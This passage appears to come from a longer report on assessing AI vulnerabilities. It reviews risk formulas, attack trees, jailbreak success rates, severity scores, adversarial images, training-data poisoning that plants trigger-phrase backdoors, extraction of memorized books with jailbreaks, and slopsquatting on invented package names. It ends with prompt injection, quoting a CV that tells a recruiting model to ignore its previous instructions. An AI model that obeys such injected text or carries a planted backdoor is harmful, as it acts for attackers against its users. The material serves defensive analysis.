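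Defenders of the formula see it as a rough guide. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and quoted the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. The formula also makes it easy for analysts to divide the work, as McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) do in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, where they assess consequences, security vulnerability and the likelihood of threats in separate phases.

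Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that nobody had shown that the formula gives better results than chance. This is a strong objection to using the formula against well-informed attackers, but for a single scenario the product is still the expected loss if the analyst estimates each factor given the ones before it. The result can be wrong when the defender changes one factor and assumes that the others will stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for storms and for accidental inputs, such as an apostrophe in a patient's surname, because neither reacts to the defenses.

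For attackers who react to defenses, Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then picks the defense with the best outcome. The defender still has to guess what the attacker wants and knows, but the model makes those assumptions explicit.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners use a different product:

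Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls the risk formula a "notional equation" in which the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Hazard here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. The paper says that in AI research, work on robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment, which it describes as making AI systems less hazardous, reduces the hazard.

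They also suggest dividing the product by people's ability to cope. Since nobody could recover from human extinction, the divisor would be zero and the risk "limitlessly great". But the equation's multiplication sign is purely symbolic, so the arithmetic can't be taken this literally. The argument is a reason to treat extinction differently from other losses, but it does not measure how likely or how bad extinction is.

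"Vulnerability" has different meanings in the two formulas. In the terrorism formula, it is the chance that an attack succeeds, and the size of the loss is a separate factor. In the disaster formula, it includes how badly the hazard harms the people it reaches. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a seat belt, which reduces vulnerability in a car crash without making the crash less likely. An analyst who moved a vulnerability score from one formula to the other could count part of the loss twice or leave it out.

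*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) uses hazard, exposure and vulnerability to identify the main source of an AI system's risk. For a system that detects skin cancer, the main source is hazard, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. A system that recommends videos or products does little harm to any one person, but exposure is very high because it influences almost everyone on a popular platform. With social robots that care for older people or teach children, errors are usually minor and few people are exposed, so the main concern is the users' vulnerability.

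General-purpose models are harder to assess because people can use them in ways their developers never expected. Zanotti and colleagues suggest limiting their use in critical areas such as medical diagnosis to reduce the hazard, and releasing them to a limited number of users first to reduce exposure. They admit that some risks may appear only when a whole society uses a system, in which case a small trial would miss them.

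The paper presents the three components as a way of analyzing risks, not as a definition of risk, and it doesn't assign them numbers or multiply them. In its analysis, though, there is no risk if any component is missing, just as a product is zero if any factor is zero. The paper discusses the vulnerability of people, not of the AI system.

### Attack trees

Both formulas treat vulnerability as a single number, but an attacker may have several ways to succeed. An attack tree, a diagram that Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999, breaks an attacker's goal into steps. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) gives the example of a thief who wants someone's PIN. The thief can steal a notebook that contains it or mount a cryptographic attack. An OR gate joins these two routes because either is enough. The cryptographic attack is an AND gate because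 it works only if the thief intercepts the victim's transactions and the encryption is weak.

Suppose stealing the notebook succeeds with probability 0.2, intercepting the transactions succeeds with probability 0.5, and the encryption is weak with probability 0.3. If all three are independent, the cryptographic route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A thief who picks the better route tries to steal the notebook and succeeds with probability 0.2. A thief who tries both routes fails only if both fail, so the probability of success is 1 − (0.8 × 0.85) = 0.32.

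Fixing the encryption makes no difference against the first thief, who wasn't going to attack it, but it reduces the second thief's chance of success from 0.32 to 0.2. An analyst who assumes the wrong kind of thief could therefore misjudge whether the repair is worth making.

A third possibility is that the thief can check whether the encryption is weak. A particular system's encryption is either weak or not, so the 0.3 describes the analyst's ignorance. If the encryption is weak, the thief intercepts the transactions and succeeds half the time. Otherwise, the thief goes for the notebook. The overall chance of success is (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.29, even though the thief tries only one route.

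| The thief's method | No repair | Encryption fixed | Notebook destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better route in advance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Tries both routes | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Checks the encryption, then picks a route | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With these numbers, destroying the notebook is the better single measure against all three thieves, and it is probably cheaper too.

*How hard can it be?* (2024) uses the best-route rule and describes the result as a worst case, because it assumes an "omniscient" attacker who knows every probability in the tree. But an attacker who can try every route does better, so the result is a worst case only if the attacker gets one try. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Yager modeled both kinds of attacker and thought it usually unrealistic that an attacker could try every available action. That is true of burglars,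 who may get caught on the first attempt, but much less true of software that tests thousands of websites overnight.

Analysts can also use trees with other quantities. To find the cheapest attack, for instance, they add the costs at an AND gate and take the smallest at an OR gate. This simple method can fail when two routes share a step, because it may count that step twice.

Oliveira and colleagues point out that attack trees have no symbol for a vulnerability. In the PIN example, the weak encryption appears as one of the attacker's steps, although it is a property of the system under attack. They also note that the best-route rule depends on an assumption about attackers that is missing from the tree.

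*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies attack trees to AI agents. It first assesses what harm could come to each asset, then uses the trees to estimate how likely that harm is in a particular deployment. The researchers applied the method to a personal agent built with OpenClaw and found that isolating the agent from the network and restricting its permissions reduced the risk by limiting what a successful prompt injection could do.

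### Attack success rates

People who test AI models usually measure vulnerability with an attack success rate. In the simplest case, this is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Many tests involve jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

A low success rate per attempt can be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, this chance is about 63% for 100 attempts. Limiting attempts therefore helps even if the model doesn't change. If the operator blocks each user after five tries, a user's chance of success falls to about 5%.

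The 63% figure depends on every request having the same chance of success. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests, one of which always works while the other 99 never do. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but if the tester repeats every request 100 times, the share of requests that succeed stays at 1%. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, may do better than the formula predicts.

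Published success rates are often hard to compare because they count the goals achieved rather than the attempts that succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Their method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, whereas the rival had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The 2026 paper compares this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

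Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very high temperature, which makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of a jailbreak's apparent power can come from repetition.

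The judge, which is often another AI model, can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked that the response contained no standard refusal phrases, but 2.7% when an AI judge checked whether the response was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English.

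They also took 50 plain requests that had all failed in their main test and repeated each one 100 times on Llama 2 at an ordinary temperature. This time the keyword judge counted all of them as successes, and the AI judge counted half. So a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse. But repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of accepting at least one out of 100 such responses.

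An attack success rate resembles vulnerability in FAIR, except that the tester decides who the attacker is and how many tries the attacker gets. It doesn't measure how often real people will attempt the attack. If the test ends with the model's response, it also leaves out the likelihood that the response causes harm.

### Severity scores and exploitation forecasts

Software companies rarely estimate probabilities for each flaw. Most start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. As *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains, the version 3.1 score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, whether it requires special privileges or help from a user, and how it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. The base score is the same for every copy of a program,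 so it comes closest of these measures to describing an intrinsic property.

A CVSS score is not a probability, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as likely to cause a loss as one that scores 4. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) notes that CVSS ignores attackers' skill, whereas the risk rating method of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) includes it. The paper suggests that skill may matter less now that language models can supply much of the knowledge. It rates several attacks on AI systems with both methods. Under OWASP's method, an attack with an overall score of 33.1 is rated "medium" and one with 32.1 is rated "high". This can happen because OWASP sorts likelihood and impact into bands before combining them, so the final rating doesn't always match the product of the two scores.

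The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit a published software vulnerability in the next 30 days. The estimate can rise overnight if attackers start using a flaw, while the flaw's CVSS base score stays the same. EPSS doesn't estimate whether anyone will attack a particular clinic or how much the clinic would lose. It covers only flaws in a public register of software vulnerabilities, so it gives no forecast for a flaw such as a company's own agent obeying instructions in letters.

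CVSS fits AI systems poorly in some respects. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research on the limitations of CVSS for systems whose behavior changes over time or varies between identical inputs. CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds, such as once in 100 attempts. This also makes it harder to use CVSS scores in attack trees, because the rules for combining probabilities don't automatically apply to severity scores. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses the scores this way for systems built on language models.

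OWASP designed the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to fill this gap for agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses version 0.5. This version averages the CVSS score with a second score out of 10 for features of the agent that could amplify the harm. It then multiplies the average by factors for the maturity of the threat and for existing safeguards.

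Averaging the CVSS score with the score for an agent's amplifying features can make a threat look less serious than CVSS alone does. In one of the paper's threats, an attacker plants misleading material for the agent to read before a payment is signed. This threat has a CVSS score of 8.3, but if the agent scored 4 for amplifying features, the average would be 6.15. The threat factor, by contrast, has too little effect. The paper sets it at 0.97, which lowers the score by only 3%, because the attacks have been demonstrated but not seen in real use.

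Version 0.5 of AIVSS adds a useful list of questions about agents that CVSS lacks, but the two scores are more informative side by side than averaged. The scheme is still changing. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and OWASP describes the document as a "living framework". A company that records an AIVSS score should therefore record the version and the scores that went into it.

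## Vulnerabilities a model acquires in training

The developer repaired the dental clinic's web form by finding and rewriting the line that pasted a patient's text into a query. Developers can't do this with a tendency that a model acquired in training. Training adjusts all the weights together, so a tendency usually depends on a great many of them, and those weights also contribute to what the model does well. The code that runs the model may contain no mistake. It combines the input with the weights correctly even when the answer is wrong.

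Developers can retrain a model on different examples, but the result is hard to predict because training that protects against one kind of attack may leave the model vulnerable to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark of 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

ISO's terms fit such tendencies, as these typical examples show:

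| Case | Property of the model | Risk source | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | It relies on faint patterns in images | Someone who slightly alters a banned picture | The model labels the picture harmless | Users of a website see the picture |
| Ordinary change of input | It relies on how certain hospitals stain tissue slides | Slides from another hospital | The model misreads a slide | A patient's treatment starts late |
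| Poisoning | It produces gibberish after a secret phrase | A saboteur who knows the phrase | The model's answer turns into gibberish | A customer can't use the service |
| Memorization | It can reproduce long passages of a novel | A user who asks for the next page | The model writes out the page | The publisher loses a sale |
| Invented package name | It recommends software that doesn't exist | A criminal who publishes software under that name | A programmer installs the software | The criminal steals the programmer's passwords |

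### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort images into classes such as "dog" and "truck". Suppose a classifier C gives an image x its correct label y. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

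Here δ is the list of changes to the image, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change, and ε is the limit the researcher sets. In a common test, brightness values run from 0 to 255 and the limit is 8, so no value may change by more than 8. A classifier's "robust accuracy" is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. Testers cannot try every alteration, so they use the strongest attacks they have, and the true robust accuracy may be lower than the one they measure.

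The usual defense is adversarial training. Developers alter each training image to increase the classifier's error as much as the limit allows, then adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

Many researchers at first regarded adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the enormous number of ways in which an image can vary. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers are often using real information that people can't see. They defined a feature as any function f that gives an image a number, such as how furry the animal in it looks. If there are two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when its sign tends to match the label:

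E[y · f(x)] > 0

E stands for the average over all images. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted alteration of every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint texture scores +1 on every dog and −1 on every cat, and a permitted alteration can shift the score by 1.5. The texture correctly identifies the animal in every unaltered photo, but an attacker can lower a dog's score to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which indicates a cat. If ear shape also averages +1 on dogs but an alteration can shift its score by only 0.1, an attacker can lower that average only to 0.9. Ordinary training doesn't favor ear shape over texture, because it rewards only accuracy on unaltered photos.

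The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photo slightly so that an ordinary classifier would put it in a class they had chosen, then relabeled the photo with that class. For example, a photo of a dog that was altered to be classified as a cat was labeled "cat", even though it still looked like a dog to people. They trained a new classifier on only these photos and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photos.

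When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the test photos right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In another version, they replaced each class's label with a fixed different one, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". Everything a person could see in the training photos was now paired with the wrong label, yet the classifier still got 43.7% of the test photos right. It must have learned to recognize real cats largely from the faint patterns the alterations had added, so real photos of cats must contain those patterns too.

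This also helps explain why an image altered to fool one model often fools others. Separately trained models are likely to learn the same faint patterns if their training data are similar.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training photos to keep only the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on these photos produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that developers could solve the problem by cleaning their data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When attacks could change brightness by at most 3 steps, the new classifier got 42.2% of the attacked photos right, compared with 3.7% for a normally trained one. When the limit was 8 steps, it got only 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the new classifier was again relying on fragile patterns,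 even though its training photos had been rebuilt from a robust classifier's features.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers remain easy to fool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 adversarially trained classifiers. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack, with a limit of 8 steps. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the best figure is 62.12% with a limit of 4 steps. The newest model on the leaderboard Bunzel used dates from 2024, so the figures may miss some later progress.

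It may be wrong to expect classifiers to reach 100% accuracy on attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicted that larger models and more data would raise this accuracy, called robust accuracy, to about 90% on CIFAR-10 and no further. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on attacked photos, because the attack had altered roughly one photo in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. On this evidence, the best classifier, at about 75%, is about 15 points below human performance.

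Developers often overestimate the robustness of a new defense because they test it with weak attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Croce and Hein, who applied a standard set of four attacks to 49 published defenses. All but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for eight the difference was more than 30 percentage points.

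Adversarial examples also work on the commercial models behind today's chatbots, which accept pictures as well as text. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that a model would describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. They prepared the pictures using only freely available models, without access to the inner workings of the commercial ones. The attack succeeded in an average of 77.1% of attempts across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Letting the models reason for longer was not a reliable defense and sometimes made the attack more effective.

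For *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers uploaded altered pictures to ordinary chat websites, as any customer might. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 all described a panda as a dog. The researchers also got unsafe pictures past content moderation, which is more serious than a wrong description.

### The same weakness without an attacker

Classifiers can also fail without an attacker, when ordinary changes in the input trigger a vulnerability. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a test in which a model must decide whether a celebrity in a photo has blond hair. The training photos include very few blond men, so models typically learn to treat being a man as evidence against blond hair. This works for most photos, but it makes the models more likely to misclassify blond men.

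Another test uses tissue slides from three hospitals for training and slides from a fourth for testing. A model may learn to rely on traces of how the first three stained their slides or collected their samples, and its accuracy may fall when those traces are missing.

Training led to these errors in the same way that it led models to rely on fragile textures, by rewarding any pattern that predicted the label, whether or not it would last. But the textures that Ilyas and colleagues studied keep working on new photos from the same source until someone tampers with them, while the staining pattern can fail as soon as the slides come from somewhere else. Some fragile patterns are easy for people to see, such as whether a celebrity is a man, which is a poor guide to hair color.

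Weather, lighting and damaged sensors can have similar effects. According to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a network trained on clear, sunny pictures may perform poorly in the rain. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers by gradually increasing the strength of changes such as snow. Within one family of models, the larger ones were more robust. Accuracy also fell at different rates for different changes, so a model that performs well in snow may perform badly under another change.

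Robust accuracy is a poor guide to these failures. The usual test covers only changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and heavy snow changes many parts of a picture by far more. Bunzel also warns that results for damaged or unfamiliar inputs may look quite different. An assessor should therefore record where the training data came from as well as the robustness score. A hospital that buys the slide-reading model can then see that its slides come from a new source and test the model on a few hundred of them before using it.

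### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can exploit this by poisoning the training data, which means planting material in it to change what a model learns. The goal is often a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a secret phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

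Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged this assumption. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other bodies, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to about 260 billion tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary ones, and each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They also varied the amount of ordinary text and trained each configuration three times, producing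 72 models in total.

With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

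In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers refine a model with selected examples. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

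Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training would last through the later stages, which are partly meant to make a model safe, so their study doesn't show that one would survive in a finished product. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also planted only simple behaviors. An attacker who wanted an agent to steal files in particular circumstances might need many more documents. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion weights.

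The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and developers filter that data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so planting a few hundred documents may be feasible. They conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger training sets offer more places to hide the documents, while the number of documents needed hardly changes.

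Data poisoning exploits one vulnerability to create another. The training process is vulnerable because it accepts text from strangers, so an attacker can plant documents that give the model a backdoor. The backdoor is a vulnerability in the model itself, and anyone who knows the trigger can exploit it. Filtering the data protects the training process, but it doesn't remove a backdoor the model has already learned.

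### Memorized training text

A language model can memorize some of its training text, so that a user can get it to reproduce that text word for word. This can harm a novelist whose book is under copyright or a patient whose records ended up on the web. In the standard test, a researcher gives the model 50 tokens (about 38 words) from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data.

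Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only long passages, of at least 100 words, that closely matched the original. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered these shares of the book:

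| Model | Share recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. They chose mainly books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorized, yet most attempts recovered 10% or less of a book. The high figures still show that safeguards on commercial products did not reliably prevent copying. The researchers told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and three months later their method still worked on some systems.

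Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without its developer's safeguards. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that some of Meta's Llama models had memorized certain books about ten times as thoroughly as in its own worst-case estimates. The researchers rebuilt a whole book from one of these models, starting with a single short prompt.

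Repetition in the training data makes memorization much more likely. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave two open models the beginnings of documents from their training data. When a passage had appeared once, the models reproduced the next 50 tokens less than 1% of the time. For passages that had appeared at least ten times, the rates were 48.5% and 45.0%, though these figures come from only 26 passages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that memorization also increases with model size. Stopping training a little sooner would probably not help much, because *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B, a small research model, did much of its memorizing early in training.

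A model can also reproduce a text it hasn't memorized, because the words are predictable or because the prompt reveals them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) reexamined a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The method had worked for a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke in 2026, long after the tested model was trained, so the model could not have memorized it.

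Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend comparing training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B passages from Wikipedia and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens. It did so for 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of newer passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. Longer passages are much harder to predict by chance, so the comparison casts little doubt on the 100-word matches from *Harry Potter*.

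The same method can detect memorized text that nobody could recover in practice. For one Llama model, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage was enough to show that the model had memorized it, because comparable new text was even less likely. A user would have to prompt the model about 10²⁷ times to see such a passage once. This may still be a vulnerability by ISO's definition, but an author worried about piracy can ignore it. Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that a model has demonstrably memorized and that a user is almost certain to obtain within a realistic number of attempts.

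### Invented package names

Programmers save time by installing packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published in public registries. A language model that helps with programming sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist, an error known as package hallucination. Programmers who try to install it usually get an error message.

But anyone can publish a package, so a criminal can ask popular models many programming questions, note which nonexistent names come up often, and publish harmful software under one of them. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers no longer have to guess which misspelled or misleading names will fool people. The next programmer who follows the model's advice gets the criminal's software instead of an error message. The model makes the same mistake before and after the criminal publishes the package, but the mistake can lead to a theft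 only once the package exists. Like McKitrick's city, the programmer becomes vulnerable because of an outside change.

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) defines a recommended package as hallucinated if it isn't in the registry, or if someone registered it only after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Without the second condition, an invented package would stop counting as hallucinated as soon as a criminal published a harmful package under its name. A safety tool that only checks whether a package exists would miss the harmful package for the same reason. A tool that compares names with an older list would catch it, but would also reject genuine new packages.

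A study presented at USENIX Security 2025 examined 16 open and closed models. According to *PackMonitor*, the researchers used about 40,000 programming questions, some from the forum Stack Overflow and others generated by language models, and collected more than a million package recommendations. The models invented package names even without trick questions. *Importing Phantoms* calls such errors "natural" and distinguishes them from "induced" errors, which occur when the user asks for a package that doesn't exist.

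*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and several defenses that leave the weights unchanged. With no defense, 24.7% of the packages the models recommended for Python were invented. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant reference material along with the question, reduced this to 11.5%. Some other methods increased the rate, one of them to 32.3%.

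These averages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. A very small Qwen model recommended more packages than any other, and nearly half of them were invented, so the results are weak evidence about the large commercial models that many programmers use. The counting method also matters. Some modules come with Python and don't appear in the registry. If the researchers had counted these as invented, the rate without a defense would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7%.

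### Defects or the price of useful learning

An assessor who uses ISO's definition can record any of these properties as a vulnerability without deciding whether something went wrong in training. But whether something did go wrong affects what developers should do. They should be able to remove a defect without losing anything valuable, but if the model acquired the property as part of learning something useful, they can reduce it only by losing some of that usefulness. Researchers have debated this question mostly for adversarial examples.

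The relabeling experiment is good evidence that adversarial examples arise at least partly because models learn fragile patterns that help them classify images. If those patterns were noise, a classifier trained on them could not have recognized unaltered photos. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because people decide which features a model ought to use and training doesn't include that preference. They accept that there may be other causes.

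Crawford and colleagues looked for attacks that don't use real patterns. They attacked one classifier and checked how much the altered photos also affected four others with the same design but different random starting weights. If the others were hardly affected, the attack had probably exploited a flaw specific to the first classifier's weights, which the researchers call an "adversarial bug". When changes were limited to 1 brightness step, about 64% of the successful attacks were of this kind by their loosest measure, compared with 0.2% at the usual limit of 8.

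These blind spots behave much more like defects. A new classifier trained on photos altered to exploit them got only 11.3% of unaltered photos right, close to guessing. Slightly cropping, rotating or recoloring one of these altered photos restored the correct answer about 86% of the time, compared with under 5% for other adversarial examples. A training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights reduced the share of blind spots at the smallest limit from 64% to 28%, and an earlier study had found that the method didn't reduce ordinary accuracy. But it left the fragile patterns as easy to manipulate as before, and an attacker who can change a photo by 8 steps rarely needs a blind spot.

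In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different cause, superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, its basic processing units, by sharing neurons among features. Features usually interfere little because only a few are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 features each add 0.02 to the score for the wrong answer, together they add 1.

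Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 neurons, so the features had to share neurons. More sharing generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the sharing. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on sharing, which they had to measure indirectly. If they are right, the vulnerability still comes from a trade-off, but the trade-off is between robustness and the number of features a network of a given size can represent.

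Another view is that adversarial examples are artifacts in the scientific sense, patterns that come partly from the instrument and not only from what is observed. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls for a theory of these artifacts and cites experiments in which people guessed what label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images, so people may be able to see some of the patterns described as "imperceptible".

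The most direct evidence that robustness reduces accuracy comes from testing robust classifiers on unaltered photos. Bunzel compared them with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design and found that they were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. Hardly any robust classifier did better than its ordinary counterpart, and the largest advantage was 0.40 points. These results show how much accuracy is lost with current methods, but not that every method must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds a fragile one. People are also both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10, but the comparison favors them because the attackers designed the alterations to fool machines.

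The evidence is less direct for the other properties. Vulnerability to poisoning seems to come with a useful ability, because a model that can learn from a few hundred documents among millions can also pick up an obscure fact or a rare language. Memorization is probably partly useful and partly a defect. A user who asks for a famous quotation wants the exact words, but nobody benefits when a model can recite a private letter because a website published it ten times, and developers could remove many of the duplicates before training. Invented package names look most like a defect, since they don't help programmers and retrieval more than halved their number without changing the weights.

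## Vulnerabilities of deployed systems that read and act

A programmer who gets a package name from a model can look it up before installing anything, but an agent may install the package itself before anyone can catch the mistake. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and job applications. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads and the model treats the text as an instruction. The letter that asked a firm's mail agent for $9,000 was an example.

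### Instructions and data in one stream

Before a model answers, the software around it joins the model's input into one sequence of tokens. For a company's mail assistant, the sequence might contain the operator's standing instructions, an employee's request and the text of five emails. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

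In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, points out that a language model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token. In one example, a recruitment system uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for an interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the system, because the recruiter feeds the CV to the model. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text into the system.

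Developers can mark where each part of the sequence begins and train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions over a CV. But the markers are tokens too, and whether the model keeps to this priority depends on its trained weights, not on a rule that the software enforces.

The tendency is hard to remove because people rely on it. Willison (2025) observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they may follow any that reach them, whoever wrote them. Suppose an employee forwards a manager's email to an agent and writes, "Please do what she asks." The agent is now supposed to follow the instructions in that email, so a rule against ever doing so would block the employee's request as well as the fraudster's letter.

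Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that many people confuse it with jailbreaking. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection. Developers who confuse the two may ignore prompt injection because they don't mind if a model embarrasses its maker.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

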